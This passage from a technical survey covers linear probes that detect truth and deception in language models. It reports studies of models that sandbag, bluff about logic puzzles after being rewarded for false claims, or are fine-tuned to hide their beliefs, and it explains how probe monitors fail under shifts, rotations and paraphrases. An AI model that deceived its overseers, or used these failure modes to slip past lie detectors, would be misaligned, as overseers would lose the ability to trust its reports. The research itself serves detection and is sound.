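The probe fitted on all domains worked in all of them, but a joint probe can do this without any common representation. Suppose that true and false coding statements lie at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and true and false medical statements at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe fitted on code, with weights (1, 0), scores every medical statement 0. A probe fitted on both domains, with weights (1, 1), classifies all four points correctly because it adds the two unrelated directions together. Ying and colleagues take the joint probe's success as proof that general truth directions exist. This is correct under their definition, which requires only that a probe can read truth from the direction.

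Ying and colleagues went on to separate the general directions from the specific ones. They fitted a probe on all domains, removed its direction from every activation, and repeated this several times. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the removal is

$$a' = a - (a\cdot v)\,v.$$

The first general direction's classification accuracy ranged from 85% for logical truth to 100% for insider trading. After removing the general directions and those that only some domains shared, the researchers still found directions that worked well in a single domain and close to chance elsewhere. In another experiment, they erased all linear information about one kind of truth and fitted new probes. These still worked perfectly in their own domains and transferred to some others, but failed completely on the rest. This pattern is hard to reconcile with either a single truth direction or a fully separate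 one for each domain.

They also tested whether the model uses these directions, by steering Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured the log of the ratio between the probabilities the model gave to the correct answer and to a wrong answer of the same type. Steering along domain-specific directions raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, so the odds in favour of the correct answer rose by about 5%. Steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The general direction therefore fails this test, at least on factual questions.

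One reason may be that the general direction mixed information about facts with information about sycophancy, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more damage. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific directions, as in the coding and medical example, and that the model uses only the specific ones. Both effects were small and came from one model and one type of question. Still, the results are rather discouraging for anyone who hopes to explain a held-out gain by a general truth direction.

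### Transfer between kinds of deception

Generalizing to a new topic is a much easier test than generalizing to a new kind of lie. *Rift* (2026) fitted each probe on a small Qwen model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history), and the probes had an AUROC of 1 on the other two. But each subject had only 12 facts, and every lie used the same template, which the paper warns the probe may have learned.

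Probes for deception do much worse when the kind of lie changes. On five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes fitted on role-play, insider trading or sandbagging had a mean AUROC of about 0.9 on new examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 in 30 tests on one of the other datasets. In all five models, probes fitted on role-play scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on sandbagging, so they usually ranked deceptive answers as more honest than honest ones. Formatting may partly explain this, because the role-play data are free conversation and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. The five models were also only reading text that Llama 3.3 70B had written, so their activations may not resemble those of a model telling its own lies.

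*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, reports a better result for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the five models. Its role-play probe scored 0.606 on sandbagging, compared with 0.157 in the other test. Yoo and Skapars read the model at layer 15, while the other test read it at about layer 9, which may explain some of the difference.

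Yoo and Skapars then tried to build a better probe from the same activations. They took the top 100 principal components of the role-play data, which are the directions along which its activations vary most. Starting with none, they added whichever component most improved the AUROC on the target dataset, and stopped when no component helped. They fitted the probe's weights only on role-play data. The AUROC rose from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14 components, and from 0.706 to 0.929 on a dataset of insider trading reports with about 15. Probes fitted directly on the target data reached 0.869 and 0.936, so the ordinary probe had apparently mixed useful directions with ones specific to role-play dialogue.

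This is better evidence of sharing than a joint probe, because the target labels decided only which components to keep. The researchers still needed those labels. When a language model picked components from descriptions of what each one seemed to represent, with no target data, the probe reached 0.881 on insider trading but only 0.662 on sandbagging, which are 78% and 25% of the possible improvement. The researchers used one model and one source dataset, and did not test whether altering the components changed the model's behaviour.

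*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) makes a single detector for all deception look less plausible. The researchers fitted probes on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, using pairs of honest and deceptive system prompts, and tested them on ten datasets. The probe fitted on a standard pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset after testing raised the mean to 0.797. The largest gain was on a part of MASK, where the standard probe scored 0.374 and one fitted on prompts about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

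Choosing the best probe after testing inflates the result, so Natarajan and colleagues also generated test data for 16 known types of deception. The probe meant for each type beat the standard probe on 12 types, but was among the best three on only 8. Scores from six of the probes, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85. Different types of deception therefore seem to share some structure, though much less than a universal detector would need.

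Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit without using probes. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 models with LoRA to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Detection transferred better between types of lie that were similar on the surface. Training on false claims of being unable to work with text pictures helped the models detect sandbagging at chess, but training on factual lies did not help them detect lies in role-play.

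The labels were noisy, since a second check changed about a quarter of them. The result also reflects what fine-tuning taught the models to report, so a model could still have a common representation of lying that this training failed to reach. Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that training GPT-4.1 to confess to false quiz answers carried over to confessing secret goals. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and training data differed, but they make it unwise to assume that such training usually carries over.

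### Falsehood, intended falsehood and instruction

Even a probe that transfers well may be detecting something other than honesty. When a model lies because a prompt told it to, at least three things are true at once: the statement is false, the model is about to say something false, and it has been told to deceive. In other situations, some of these can be true without the others.

| Situation | Statement is false | Model intends a falsehood | Model was told to deceive |
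|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, correct answer | No | No | No |
| Lie told on instruction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Lie to please a user | Yes | Yes | No |
| True answer despite an order to lie | No | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only honest, correct answers and lies told on instruction, a probe for any of the three properties will fit the data perfectly. It will also transfer perfectly to any new domain with the same two kinds of example.

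Long and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B whether statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan" were true. The system prompt told the model to be truthful, told it to be deceptive, or was neutral. Llama judged 97% of simple affirmative statements correctly under the truthful prompt. Under the deceptive prompt it judged only 10% correctly, so it usually gave the opposite of the right answer. Probes predicted Llama's answers well under all three prompts. Long and colleagues suggest that the model keeps the facts internally and that later layers reverse the answer.

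The probes were fitted separately for each prompt. When a model nearly always reverses the truth, a probe for "the model will answer False" is also a probe for "the statement is true", so its accuracy can't show which of these the activations represent. It would help to fit a probe under the truthful prompt and apply it unchanged under the deceptive one. A probe that tracks the truth of the statement would still rank true statements above false ones, while one that tracks the coming answer would reverse that ranking.

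The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the average features under the truthful and deceptive prompts differed most between layers 10 and 16, while those under the truthful and neutral prompts stayed similar. But the averages combined true and false statements, so the instruction alone could have produced the difference.

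Natarajan and colleagues argue that their probes detect an intention to deceive. Each training pair presented the same factual statement with an honest prompt and with a deceptive one. The researchers left out the last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on how the statement ended. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained only 2.5%. This is evidence against the idea that the probes detect falsehood, but it doesn't show whether they detect the intention to deceive or the instruction to do so, because the label only records which prompt the model received. In one test, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answered a question about faulty software, and the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify a truthful answer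 as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

When honest and dishonest answers follow the same prompt, a probe cannot use the instruction to tell them apart. In the expectation-inverted data, where true statements count as lies, a probe that tracked only literal truth would score near 0, and one that tracked only the breach of expectation would score near 1. Ying and colleagues' probes for plain truth scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 responses from models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed, especially when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

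Another way to remove the clue is to train the model to lie, so that the prompt doesn't have to ask for it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 models that hide what they believe and checked the hidden beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Both activation probes in the study worked on prompted lies but did much worse on these models. One would expect this if the probes had partly learned to recognise the instruction to lie, though the extra training could also have shifted the activations.

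### Domains named before training

The developers in the coding-to-medicine example should therefore test whether the model represents truth and deception the same way in both domains before they start honesty training, using the exact model they intend to train. They would choose a layer, fit a probe on the model's true and false coding reports, and apply it unchanged to medical answers, with the same system prompt for honest and dishonest examples. They would also steer the model along the probe's direction in both domains to test whether the model uses that direction.

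Suppose the coding probe has an AUROC of 0.88 on medical answers and 0.55 on sycophantic lies, and steering along the probe's direction changes the model's answers in both coding and medicine. If honesty training changes this direction, the developers can reasonably propose that it changed a mechanism shared by coding and medicine, but they can't extend the claim to sycophancy, even if the model also becomes less sycophantic.

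The developers would also have to choose the medical labels carefully. Most of the datasets above distinguish true statements from false ones or honest answers from lies, but the medical gain is that the model admits when it is guessing. A model can guess correctly, so a direction that separates true answers from false ones may not separate solid answers from guesses. If the developers ran these tests only after training, they also couldn't tell whether training had changed a representation that the two domains already shared or had created a new shared one.

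## Frozen and refitted probes before and after training

Suppose developers have found that a probe fitted on the original model's coding reports also works on its medical answers. They then train the model for honesty and want to know whether the training changed what the probe measures. They can't learn this from a single probe score on the trained model. If the old probe does worse, the model may have lost the information or may now represent it in a different direction. If a new probe fitted on the trained model does as well as the old one did, the activations may still have changed a lot. To distinguish these cases, the developers need both probes and both versions of the model.

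### Two probes on two models

The basic design has five steps:

1. The developers choose a layer and a set of labelled texts, such as true and false reports about code, and divide the texts into a fitting set and a test set.
2. They run the same texts through the original model and the trained model, and record the activations at the same layer and token positions.
3. They fit a probe on the original model's activations for the fitting set. This is the frozen probe.
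4. They fit a second probe, with the same settings, on the trained model's activations. This is the refitted probe.
5. They apply each probe to both models' activations for the test set, and report the AUROC separately from the accuracy at the original cutoff.

Testing both probes on both the original and trained models gives four sets of scores. Researchers often leave out the refitted probe's scores on the original model, but these help show what training changed. If the refitted probe also separates true from false reports in the original model, its direction already carried that information before training. If it does much worse there, training may have added something new.

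Both models have to process the same texts. If each wrote its own answers, the trained model would lie less and word its admissions differently, and those differences alone would change its activations. But a model reading a prepared answer may not be in the same state as a model composing one, so repeating the measurement on each model's own answers is worthwhile.

Training can also change the labels. In the medical example, an answer counts as a guess if it varies from one attempt to the next, and honesty training could make some answers more stable. The fairest comparison uses only questions that have the same label in both models.

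### Shift, rotation and loss

Suppose a probe's scores average +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the cutoff is 0, the probe classifies either kind of statement correctly with probability Φ(1), or 84%, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

For the AUROC, take the score of a random true statement minus the score of a random false one. This difference averages 2, and its standard deviation is √2 because it combines two independent lots of noise. The chance that it is positive is

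$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(1.41) = 0.92.$$

If training shifts both classes by +2, their averages become +3 and +1. The gap is still 2, so the AUROC is still 0.92. But at the old cutoff, the probe now classifies nearly all the true statements correctly and only 16% of the false ones, so its accuracy falls to 58%. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a real case, in which activations for harmful text drifted across a frozen probe's cutoff during fine-tuning but remained separable from those for harmless text.

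Suppose the two classes start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with unit-variance noise in every direction. If training rotates the line between them by 60 degrees, they move to (0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The frozen probe uses only the first coordinate, where the gap has shrunk from 2 to 1, so its AUROC falls to Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. A refitted probe uses both coordinates and still reaches 0.92. A rotation by θ multiplies the gap along the old direction by cos θ, so small rotations have little effect, and at 30 degrees the frozen probe still scores 0.89. At 90 degrees it is at chance, and beyond that it ranks most pairs in the wrong order.

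Finally, suppose the classes move closer together, to (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), without rotating. Some information is lost, and both probes score 0.76. The frozen probe also scored 0.76 after the 60-degree rotation, so the developers need the refitted probe to tell the two changes apart.

| Change in the activations | Frozen AUROC | Frozen accuracy at old cutoff | Refitted AUROC | Explanation it fits |
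|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 84% | 0.92 | Changed readout |
| Both classes shift by +2 | 0.92 | 58% | 0.92 | Activations moved along an unchanged direction |
| Classes move apart, to +2 and −2 | 0.998 | 98% | 0.998 | Sharper truth representation |
| Direction rotates by 60 degrees | 0.76 | 69% | 0.92 | None of the four by itself |
| Classes move together, to +0.5 and −0.5 | 0.76 | 69% | 0.76 | None of the four |

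A rotation need not change the model's answers, since the later layers can adjust to the new direction. A loss of information can't explain a gain in honesty either. If the medical model says "I'm not sure" more often but a refitted probe can no longer separate its guesses from its solid answers, the likelier explanation is that it now hedges more in general.

The table has no row for separate local changes because the developers can detect them only by repeating the measurements in each domain. For example, scores might shift by +2 on coding reports and not at all on medical answers.

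The frozen probe can also fail to detect that training sharpened the representation. Suppose training leaves the first coordinate unchanged but adds a difference in the second, so that the classes lie at (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The frozen probe still scores 0.92, while a refitted one scores 0.999. On the original model, the refitted probe scores only 0.74, because it relies mostly on the second coordinate, which was just noise before training.

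### A refitted probe that reverses

Refitting has its own risk, because the new probe may track the answer the model is supposed to give instead of the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game in which the system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival, and the model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those conversations could be tracking either. With a rival, they are always opposite, so a probe that tracks the required answer will have an AUROC near 0 for the truth on those conversations.

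Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with reinforcement learning until it lied to every rival in the test. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally conversations had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value when tested on rival conversations. A probe fitted on both kinds had an AUROC of 1.000. Without the second result, a reader might have concluded that training had made the model hide or lose the truth. The second probe was also fitted on about twice as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement. The true value was also written in the prompt, so this probe may simply read a stored copy of it.

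In another experiment, Jayabahu kept the weights of Llama 3.1 8B fixed and changed only the system prompt. A probe fitted only on ally conversations under one prompt and applied unchanged under 14 others had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival conversations. When Jayabahu refitted the probe for each prompt, again using only ally conversations, the range was 0.080 to 1.000. Under one prompt, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080, although both were perfect on new ally conversations. The apparent reversal occurred because the fitting data did not determine what the probe should track.

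The same could happen to developers who compare refitted probes before and after honesty training. This is another reason to fit probes on honest and dishonest answers given under the same instructions. Developers should also be suspicious if a refitted probe does much worse than a frozen one.

### How far probes drift in practice

The most careful comparison of rotation with accuracy concerns harmful requests, not honesty. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) fitted probes on four base models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families to separate unsafe requests from safe ones. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's chat model and a distilled model that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on about 800,000 examples prepared with its stronger model R1. The safe and unsafe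 test requests use the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"

The direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one rotated by 31 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Yet the frozen probes' AUROC, which was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of requests from other sources, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

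The cosine formula predicts that a frozen probe would keep 82% to 86% of the distance between the classes in the distilled models. The probes kept 88% to 98%. Some of the rotation was probably in directions that don't affect the probes' scores, though Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory.

Tsatsos also measured 38 control directions, built the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a request starts with "How". These rotated by similar amounts under distillation, so heavy fine-tuning seems to rotate directions in general by about 30 degrees. If the developers found that their truth direction had rotated by 30 degrees, they would need controls like these before attributing the rotation to honesty training.

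The cutoff transferred less well to the distilled models. On harmless requests that sound harmful, the probes' false positive rate was 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. The AUROC on that set of requests changed by at most 0.042. The scores appear to have shifted, which an auditor who reported only the AUROC would have missed.

The methods apply to honesty better than the numerical results do. Harmfulness is a property of the user's request, whereas an honesty probe has to detect a property of the model's own answer. Honesty training also targets the property that the probe is meant to measure, so it might move the honesty direction more than distillation moved the harmfulness direction. On the other hand, a short LoRA run is a much smaller intervention than distillation. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that models trained by reinforcement learning alone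 had activations almost identical to the base model's, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. The probes still worked on these models, but this is weak evidence of their robustness because the activations had barely changed. A report that a frozen probe still works should therefore include how far the activations moved.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used frozen truth probes to check the side effects of different ways to give a model new beliefs by fine-tuning it on invented documents. The usual way is to train the chat model directly. The alternative, which they call grafting, is to train the base model and add the resulting change in weights to the chat model. They fitted the probes on the unmodified chat model, using 1,600 statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts, and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned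 versions.

On plain statements of this kind, the probes performed almost as well after training as before. For Qwen3 14B, the AUROC fell from 1.000 to about 0.98 after direct training and to 0.991 after grafting. When the statements were in a chat format, it fell further after direct training, from about 0.97 to between 0.87 and 0.90.

The probes' AUROC fell most on statements about whether people, companies and objects are real or made up. It dropped from 0.84 to 0.65 after direct training of Qwen3 14B, and to 0.75 after grafting. In Llama 3.3 70B, it stayed within about three points of the original. Nutter and colleagues did not report refitted probes for these statements, so a rotation could explain the fall. But the Qwen model's answers had also changed. After direct training, it gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. A frozen probe that still works on ordinary facts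 but fails where the model's answers have also changed may be tracking a real change in what the model represents.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, compare the two kinds of probe directly on a task unrelated to honesty. The model reads a list pairing names with tasks, then some filler, and must say which task goes with a given name. Across reinforcement learning checkpoints, a frozen probe's accuracy at decoding the right task fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss. The researchers warn that this gap doesn't separate rotation from lost information. A shift could also have contributed, since accuracy, unlike AUROC, depends on where the probe's boundaries lie.

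### Detectors that fail on models trained to lie

Cooney found a much larger drop in lie detectors than any of these. On prompted lies, the median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so 0.5 is chance.) On the 13 models that Cooney had trained to hide what they believe, the two activation probes scored 0.65 and 0.52. A third detector, which uses the probabilities that the model gives to answers to unrelated questions, scored 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82, but the comparison was unfair because Cooney had used the same reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

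Training may not have caused the whole drop. Some of the 13 models used what they knew about a user's gender and then denied knowing it. When Cooney prompted models to do this, the weaker probe and the unrelated-questions detector also failed, so they apparently can't detect this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The better probe worked on the prompted version and failed only on the trained one, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its failure.

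Even then, the probe may have relied on the instruction to lie, or fine-tuning may have shifted or rotated the activations. Balanced accuracy depends on the cutoff, and in the worked example a shift alone lowered accuracy from 84% to 58%, about the same drop as in Cooney's study.

A more interesting possibility is that the trained models no longer represent their denials as lies. Their written reasoning shows that they have the information, but training could have made the denial automatic, with no internal signal that it is false. The frozen probe's AUROC and a probe refitted on the same models would help distinguish these explanations. If the frozen probe's AUROC stayed high, the problem would be the cutoff. If only the refitted probe worked, the information would have survived in a different direction. If both failed, the models might have lost the signal, or a linear probe at that layer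 might be unable to read it.

Honesty training works in the opposite direction, but it raises the same problem. If a probe flags fewer lies after honesty training, the model may have become more honest, or the probe may have stopped detecting lies reliably.

### Controls for the effects of fine-tuning

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) shows why it is a bad idea to fit a probe that separates the trained model's activations from the original's and call its direction the honesty direction.

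Zolfaghari used LoRA to make two versions of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One version learned from correct answers to questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and the other from plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari calls the second version dishonest but doesn't claim that it knows the right answers. A probe separated the two versions' activations with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in all five models, and in four of them it did so within the first three layers. For those four, its AUROC was also at least 0.993 on questions from MMLU, a test of school and university subjects.

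The probe's high score may not reflect honesty. The same procedure gave an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.84 on the original models, where the weights were the same for both classes, so the probe must have relied on differences in the text. The rest of the separation might have come from any difference between the two fine-tuned models, including differences unrelated to honesty.

To control for this, Zolfaghari trained two more LoRA versions of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to the difference between correct and incorrect answers. A probe separated these two versions with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from layer 1 onwards, so fine-tuning evidently leaves a trace in the activations whatever the content of the data. The direction of this trace had little overlap with the supposed honesty direction, with an average cosine similarity below 0.05. Removing the trace direction still raised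 the honesty probe's log loss (which penalizes confident mistakes most heavily) by 4% to 23%, so the two signals are largely but not completely distinct.

The frozen and refitted design avoids the worst of this problem, because each probe separates true from false statements within a single model. A fingerprint that is the same for both classes can't help a probe separate them, but it can shift all the scores at once. The developers would look for the same uniform shift if they suspected that training had moved activations along an unchanged direction. They should therefore fine-tune a second copy of the original model with the same LoRA settings and the same amount of coding data, but without examples of admitting failure. If scores shift by 2 after honesty training and by 1.8 after the neutral training, most of the shift is unrelated to honesty.

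Shuffling the labels is an easier control, but it checks for a different problem. The researcher assigns "true" and "false" at random, then refits and tests the probe as usual. The probe has nothing to learn from random labels, so an AUROC well above 0.5 would mean that something is wrong with the test, such as information leaking from the fitting set. Zolfaghari got 0.495 to 0.500. This doesn't rule out the fingerprint, because shuffling the labels also hides a real difference between two fine-tuned models.

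Researchers should also group their data by question, so that all versions of a question and its answers go into the same set, either fitting or test. Otherwise the probe can score well by matching a test example to a near-copy in the fitting set. The first version of Zolfaghari's fingerprint test had a similar problem, because some activations in the two sets were bit-for-bit identical. Zolfaghari corrected this by keeping duplicates together, and the fingerprint remained. For the main probes, grouping by question lowered the AUROC by at most 0.019.

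The probes did far worse on paraphrases. Zolfaghari reworded 106 questions by replacing words, changing the sentence structure, and translating them into another language and back. AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 for every model and every kind of rewording. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on how the questions are phrased.

That explanation fits poorly with the near-perfect scores on MMLU, whose questions are quite different. A probe that distinguished the two fine-tuned models by their fingerprints would do well on MMLU regardless of the wording. It might fail on the paraphrases if those came from different fine-tuned models, which is possible because Zolfaghari lost the original computing environment and warns that the paraphrase and steering experiments may have used different LoRA settings. Either way, the probe does not seem to have found a general representation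 of honesty.

A text-only baseline would reveal some of these problems earlier. Tsatsos trained a classifier only on the characters in each request, and it scored an AUROC of 0.73 on the main test set, where the probes scored 0.88 to 0.93. On the second set, the classifier scored 0.64, and one of the probes beat it by only 0.03. To check honesty probes, the developers would train the same kind of classifier on the wording of the true and false reports.

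Zolfaghari also tried steering, to see whether the direction affects what a model says. Zolfaghari added the direction to the version trained on correct answers, at up to twice the average length of an activation, and counted wrong answers to 60 questions at each strength. In Llama 3.1 8B, wrong answers rose from 53% without steering to 80% when the direction was added at a strength of 1, but they also rose to 78% when it was subtracted. Many of the sampled outputs were a single word or short string repeated dozens of times, which is not surprising when the added vector is as long as the activation itself. The automatic scoring compared each output with the right and wrong answers, which means little when the output is gibberish. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the direction is causal. A fairer test would use much smaller steps and discard incoherent answers before counting the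 wrong ones.

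## Cases where the report changed and the representation stayed

Training may often change a model's reports about its information while leaving the information in place. This is the changed-readout explanation of the medical gain, in which probes give the same results before and after training.

Most of the evidence that a model's reports can change while its representations stay the same comes from training that made its answers worse. If the information remains after such training, then other training could improve the answers without adding any information.

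### A model that learns to bluff

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model on small logic puzzles with a reward that could favour false claims. Each puzzle lists some facts, some rules such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and a goal. The model has to say whether the goal is derivable. If it answers "derivable", it should give a proof, and if "underivable", it should list everything that follows from the facts. A program checks the proof or the list.

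The reward is 1 for a valid proof, r for a valid list, 0 for a faulty list, and a fixed amount b for answering "derivable" without a valid proof. The researchers included b to imitate code review, where tests can show that a program has a bug but not that it has none. On an underivable puzzle, a model that produces a valid list with probability p has an expected reward of pr for an honest attempt and b for a false claim. The starting model, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, had p = 0.77. If r = 0.7 and b = 0.6, its expected reward is 0.54 for an honest attempt, which is less than the 0.6 it gets for lying.

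The starting model gave the honest answer on about 99% of underivable puzzles. In ten runs with pr/b below 1, this fell to 1% or less. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a probe on the starting model's activations at the last token of the prompt, and it classified 99% of puzzles correctly as derivable or underivable. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 on the ten resulting models without refitting, and refitted probes were 97.5% to 98.8% accurate. However, at its original cutoff of zero, the original probe classified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles as derivable.

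Bottman and Oblomkov call this bluffing because the collapsed models still represent the difference between the two kinds of puzzle but no longer report it. If the models had stopped representing the difference, their reports would be ordinary errors.

The collapsed models still carried information about whether a puzzle was derivable, but the representation did change. Underivable puzzles in these models had average probe scores between +2 and +13, compared with −9 to −18 in models that ended honest. Derivable puzzles in the collapsed models averaged +22 to +27, still well above the underivable ones. If the later layers still treated a score above zero as "derivable", this shift in the underivable scores alone would produce the false answers. The result therefore fits activations moving along a direction at least as well as a changed readout.

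The probe may also have been tracking the model's verdict instead of the truth, since the verdict and the truth agreed on nearly every puzzle in the starting model. If training made the model lean more towards "derivable" on underivable puzzles, the probe's scores for those puzzles would rise past zero but stay below the scores for derivable ones, which is the pattern the researchers found. But the probe didn't match the verdict exactly. In one collapsed model, the probe classified about 45% of underivable puzzles correctly, while the model answered only 1% of them honestly.

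The most useful comparison for honesty training is between two groups of four runs, all with pr/b = 0.95. In the first group, the program checked the model's lists. As the model got better at writing valid lists, honest attempts earned more reward, and after an early fall in honesty it ended up 68% to 85% honest. In the second group, honest answers earned the same average reward at the start, but the reward was random and didn't depend on whether the list was valid. These models ended up at most 1% honest. The frozen probe's AUROC hardly reflected this difference. It was 0.994 to 0.999 in the honest group and 0.963 to 0.987 in the dishonest one.

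These results come from one small model and a linear probe at one token position. The model can also work out the right answer from the prompt, whereas it would have to recall a medical fact from memory. On puzzles with longer proofs, the frozen probe's AUROC in six collapsed models was slightly lower, at 0.895 to 0.953, but the probe had been only 90% accurate to begin with.

### Honesty that returns after 60 updates

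In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a more ordinary way to damage honesty. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, which made it much less likely to admit when it could not answer. They then trained it on examples where the right response was "I don't know", and its honesty rebounded sharply after only 60 weight updates.

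Shi and colleagues also fitted probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. Probes fitted before the HotpotQA training still had a high AUROC afterwards, as did probes refitted on the fine-tuned model. They conclude that fine-tuning damaged the model's ability to express its awareness of what it knows but left the awareness itself intact.

The speed of the recovery supports this, because 60 updates seem too few to teach a model from scratch which questions it can answer. If honesty training quickly made a model more honest on subjects it wasn't trained on, that might likewise mean that training had connected existing information to the answers, although a model can also quickly learn to say "I don't know" to everything.

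The results of the full recovery training, which used up to 5,000 examples, suggest that this was part of what happened. Averaged over five benchmarks, the F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions rose from 52% to 71%. But the gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions rose only from 31 to 33 percentage points. F1 is generous to indiscriminate refusal. If half the questions are unanswerable, a model that refuses all of them has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is

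$$\frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1} = 0.67.$$

Shi and colleagues developed a repair method that provides better evidence. They selected neurons (individual units of the network) that fine-tuning had changed substantially and that mattered for honesty but not much for HotpotQA. They restored these neurons' earlier weights, with a correction to fit them to the rest of the network. The refusal gap rose to 43 points, while accuracy on HotpotQA hardly changed. Restoring the same number of random neurons with the same correction gave a gap of 36 points. So reversing selected weight changes made the model better at choosing which questions to refuse. This fits a damaged readout, although the old weights might also have restored part of the representation.

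It is less certain what the probes detected. The benchmarks include questions with false premises and questions about things that don't exist, so a probe could score well by detecting that a question is odd. The medical example is harder for a probe, because a question the model can't answer may look ordinary.

### Text positions and the answer position

A probe's position can determine whether it finds any change. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained (chat) versions, could judge if a person or an AI wrote a German text. The prompt put the question after the text, so information about the text could reach the answer only through later token positions.

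Laubrock measures how well probes and answers separate the two kinds of text with d′, which is the distance between the classes in standard deviations:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}).$$

In the earlier worked example, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponded to a d′ of 2. A d′ of zero means the ranking is no better than chance, and a negative d′ means it is mostly backwards. The probes' median d′ was 1.35 on short chat messages and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The d′ for the models' own answers was often close to zero or negative, and post-training lowered it by 0.34 on average.

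Laubrock applied probes fitted on one version of a model to the other version. The probes' average loss was at most 0.15 at any depth on the text's tokens, but it reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The test on the text's tokens is informative mainly for the short chats, because many of the other probes were already at their maximum. Refitted probes at the last token also did worse after post-training in four of the six model families, so some information there became harder to read.

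In two models, Laubrock also copied activations from one version into the other while the second was running. At layer 16 of 32, copying the activations from the text itself changed almost nothing, while copying those from after the text transferred the whole difference between versions. Apertus had a d′ of 0.43 before supervised fine-tuning and −0.04 afterwards. The later version scored 0.41 when it received the earlier version's activations from after the text. Below layer 14, however, the text's own activations carried part of the difference in Apertus.

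The analogy with honesty is limited because authorship is a property of a text the model reads, not of a claim it makes, and a model that misjudges authorship isn't lying. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies also did at least as well as the probes, so the probes may have detected little more than vocabulary. The study shows that a probe can transfer at one position and fail at another, but we can't infer from it how often honesty training produces this pattern.

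Laubrock's test on true and false negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", measures something closer to honesty. The table shows Laubrock's d′ values converted to AUROC.

| AUROC on negated statements | OLMo 2, before | OLMo 2, after | Apertus, before | Apertus, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe fitted on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe fitted on affirmative statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
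| Model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

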